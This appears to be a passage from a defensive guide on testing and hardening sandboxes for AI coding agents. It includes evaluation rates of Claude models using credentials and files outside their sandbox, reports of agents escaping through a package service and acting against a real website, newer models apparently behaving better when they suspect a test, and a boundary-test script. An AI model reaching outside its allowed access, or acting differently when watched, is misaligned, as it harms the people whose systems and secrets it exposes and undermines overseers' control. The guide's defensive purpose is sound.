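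Impossible tasks are relevant to both settings. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through the package service. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. An agent can also get stuck during ordinary work. If the proxy in the running example blocks the package registry, the agent cannot finish, and it needs an acceptable way to stop and report the problem.

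The network lessons apply regardless of the model's intentions. If an agent installs a malicious package, the package's code can use any open connection or weak internal service available to the agent.

### How often Claude models used what lay outside

Two sets of tests by Anthropic give rates for more ordinary work. Before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, the company ran its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Most of the tasks could not be completed without them.

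*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives agents routine tasks and places something useful outside the sandbox. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the evaluation has more than 1,700 scenarios and 26 sandboxes, each with a configuration mistake or an easily found flaw. Siren counts an action as misuse only when no reasonable reading of the task would permit it, so its figures are not comparable with those from the release tests.

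| Model | Release tests: used resources outside | Siren: misused resources outside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

Newer models did much better in both, but in Siren they still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Looking outside a real sandbox can be enough to send a secret to the model provider.

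The newer models may have behaved better partly because they suspected a test. Their reasoning mentioned this possibility in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The researchers could not tell whether suspicion or training made the newer models more careful. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) adds that the models ran without the protections of released products and that the rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour.

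The model reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often when the researchers described the sandbox to it and gave it six rules. One rule forbade reading the host's files outside the workspace, and another told the model to stop and report when a task needed access it did not have. With these instructions, the newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. A tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced the rate, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

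The developer should put these rules in the project's `CLAUDE.md` because they are easy to add. They do not replace the sandbox boundary, since even a 2% crossing rate would mean about 20 crossings in 1,000 sessions under the same conditions.

### Checking that forbidden actions fail

The developer can test most of the boundary with a short script. This one suits the container from the running example, with the proxy allowing only the two package hosts:

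```bash
#!/bin/bash
result=0
must_work() { "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 || { echo "BLOCKED: $*"; result=1; }; }
must_fail() { "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1 && { echo "OPEN: $*"; result=1; }; }

must_work curl -f --max-time 10 https://pypi.org/simple/pip/
must_fail curl -k --max-time 10 https://example.com/
must_fail curl -k --max-time 10 --noproxy '*' https://1.1.1.1/

must_work touch /work/sandbox-test
must_fail touch /work/.git/sandbox-test
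must_fail head -c 1 "$HOME/.aws/credentials"

exit "$result"
```

The script prints nothing if the sandbox works as intended. The first `must_fail` line requests an unlisted host through the proxy. The second tries to connect directly to an IP address, to confirm that programs cannot reach the internet by ignoring the proxy settings. The last two check that the agent cannot change the project's git data or read the cloud key.

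The script also tests permitted actions because, if the image did not include `curl`, every forbidden connection would fail and the network would appear closed. The `must_work` lines would fail too, revealing the problem. The `-k` option makes `curl` ignore certificate errors, which would otherwise look like a block. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it may return an error page for a forbidden request, and the script will wrongly report an open connection. The proxy's log will show whether it blocked the request.

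The agent should run the script through its normal shell tool, because a command the developer types may run outside the sandbox. The script does not test the harness's file tools, web tools, hooks or MCP servers. The developer can ask the agent to open a harmless file outside the project with its file tool and to fetch an unlisted page with its web tool. Every MCP server that can read files or contact the internet needs the same two checks. If the agent can reach other machines, the connection tests should also run on those machines.

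### Planted credentials and missing log entries

A planted credential tests whether anyone would notice a theft. The company can create a key in its own cloud account, give it no permissions, put it in a file that no task needs, and set an alert for any attempt to use it. The company can also set an alert for any read of the file, but an agent that searches the whole project will set off a false alarm.

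To test the alert too, someone should use the planted key from an ordinary computer and measure how long the warning takes to reach a person who can stop the agent. OpenAI's experience in June suggests also asking that person what they would do next.

Each test action should leave a record, and the developer can search for these after running the script:

| Test | Record to look for |
|---|---|
| Any command | A tool call in the transcript or the exported events |
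| Request to `example.com` | A refusal in the proxy's log |
| Direct connection to `1.1.1.1` | A firewall entry, if a firewall logs blocked traffic |
| Write to `/work/.git` | A failed attempt in the file audit log, if a rule covers that directory |
| Use of the planted key | An alert from the cloud account |

If the action fails but leaves no record, the monitoring isn't working even though the restriction is. This is easy to overlook because the test script will still pass. In a container with no outside connection, a direct attempt to connect may never reach a firewall, so the tool call may be the only record of it.

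### Repeating the tests after changes

A sandbox that passes its tests can develop gaps later. OpenAI says gaps often come from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. The developer should therefore repeat the tests after updating the harness, container image, kernel or proxy, and after adding an allowed domain, a mount or an MCP server. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work.

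The easiest way to keep this habit is to have the container run the script before it starts the agent. If the script finds a problem, the container exits. This adds a few seconds to each start, or longer if a blocked connection has to time out.

A fixed test script catches only the mistakes its author thought of. OpenAI's connection attempts on 6 July failed, which would have made the rebuilt package service look safe, but agents found another way through it two days later. A company that runs untrusted code should also pay people to look for new ways out of the sandbox, while a solo developer can reasonably rely on the script and on installing updates promptly.

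### Sandboxes that fail open

A program fails open if it keeps running without a protection that cannot start. Claude Code does this by default when its sandbox is unavailable, and shows a warning. A developer at the keyboard may see the warning, but nobody will during an overnight run. With `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` turned on, Claude Code fails closed, meaning it stops instead.

The developer can test this on a spare machine or virtual machine by temporarily removing bubblewrap and trying to start a session. Claude Code should fail to start. Checking the settings file is not enough, because a misspelt setting or one in the wrong file may have no effect.

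A sandbox can also start normally but enforce less than its owner expects. GitLab's advisory describes such a flaw in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, where the strictest network setting could give the weakest protection. Checking that the sandbox process was running would not have revealed the flaw.

If a system update breaks a sandbox that fails closed, the agent cannot work until someone repairs the sandbox. That is the right result for unattended work or for a machine that holds a valuable key. For supervised work on public code, a developer may prefer to see a warning and decide whether to continue without the sandbox.

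### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

After the July incidents, Anthropic set stricter requirements for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and it follows the same rules itself. By default, the sandbox has no internet access except to the model's own service, and the key for that service stays outside the sandbox. The evaluators check this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

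Evaluators also use the model to test its own sandbox. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Developers should not try the escape test on a working laptop, because a successful escape would put the agent on that laptop. Having a model review the configuration is safe and often useful.

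Evaluators must also confirm that each challenge has a solution, and every prompt must state which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Anthropic wants evaluators to write these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim can lead the model to treat real systems as simulated, whereas an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

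An experiment with one of the July transcripts supports this advice. Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.7 from points in the transcript where it was dealing with the real company's website. The model acted against the site in about 69% of reruns. The rate fell to about 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the user forcefully prohibited it. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. The experiment covers one model in one situation, and Mythos 5 was harder to stop in its own case, so evaluators still need a live monitor that can end the run.

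### Scoring enforcement from 0 to 4

A simple score can help an operator compare controls that look similar in a settings file. The levels below are a rule of thumb and not an industry standard:

| Score | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the model's own choice | A prompt that tells the agent not to use the internet |
| 1 | A setting or filter that running code can ignore | A proxy address in an environment variable |
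| 2 | The operating system, but the harness can run commands without the limit | Claude Code's shell sandbox with default settings |
| 3 | A boundary that the harness cannot lift and that fails closed | The whole agent in a container whose only connection leads to a proxy |
| 4 | Two boundaries under separate control, both recently tested | A microVM whose traffic also passes through a firewall it cannot change |

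The operator should score each route out of the sandbox separately, because an average would hide the least protected one. AISI's virtual machines protected its own systems well, but its agents had open internet access, so a score for the virtual machines would not have measured the risk to outsiders. At OpenAI, the block on direct connections held even after an agent had taken over a virtual machine, but the package service provided a way around it.

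The score also doesn't account for misuse of permitted connections. In the Claude Cowork attack, the proxy enforced its allowlist correctly, but the files still left through Anthropic's own service. The levels are not evenly spaced, so a 4 is not twice as safe as a 2. Any score may also no longer be accurate after someone changes the system.

In the running example, a container that passes the script and fails closed would score 3 for both files and network. That is enough for one new package on a machine where the cloud key is out of reach. If the developer later adds an MCP server that runs on the host with full access, the container's score does not cover that server, which scores 0 until something limits what it can read and where it can connect.
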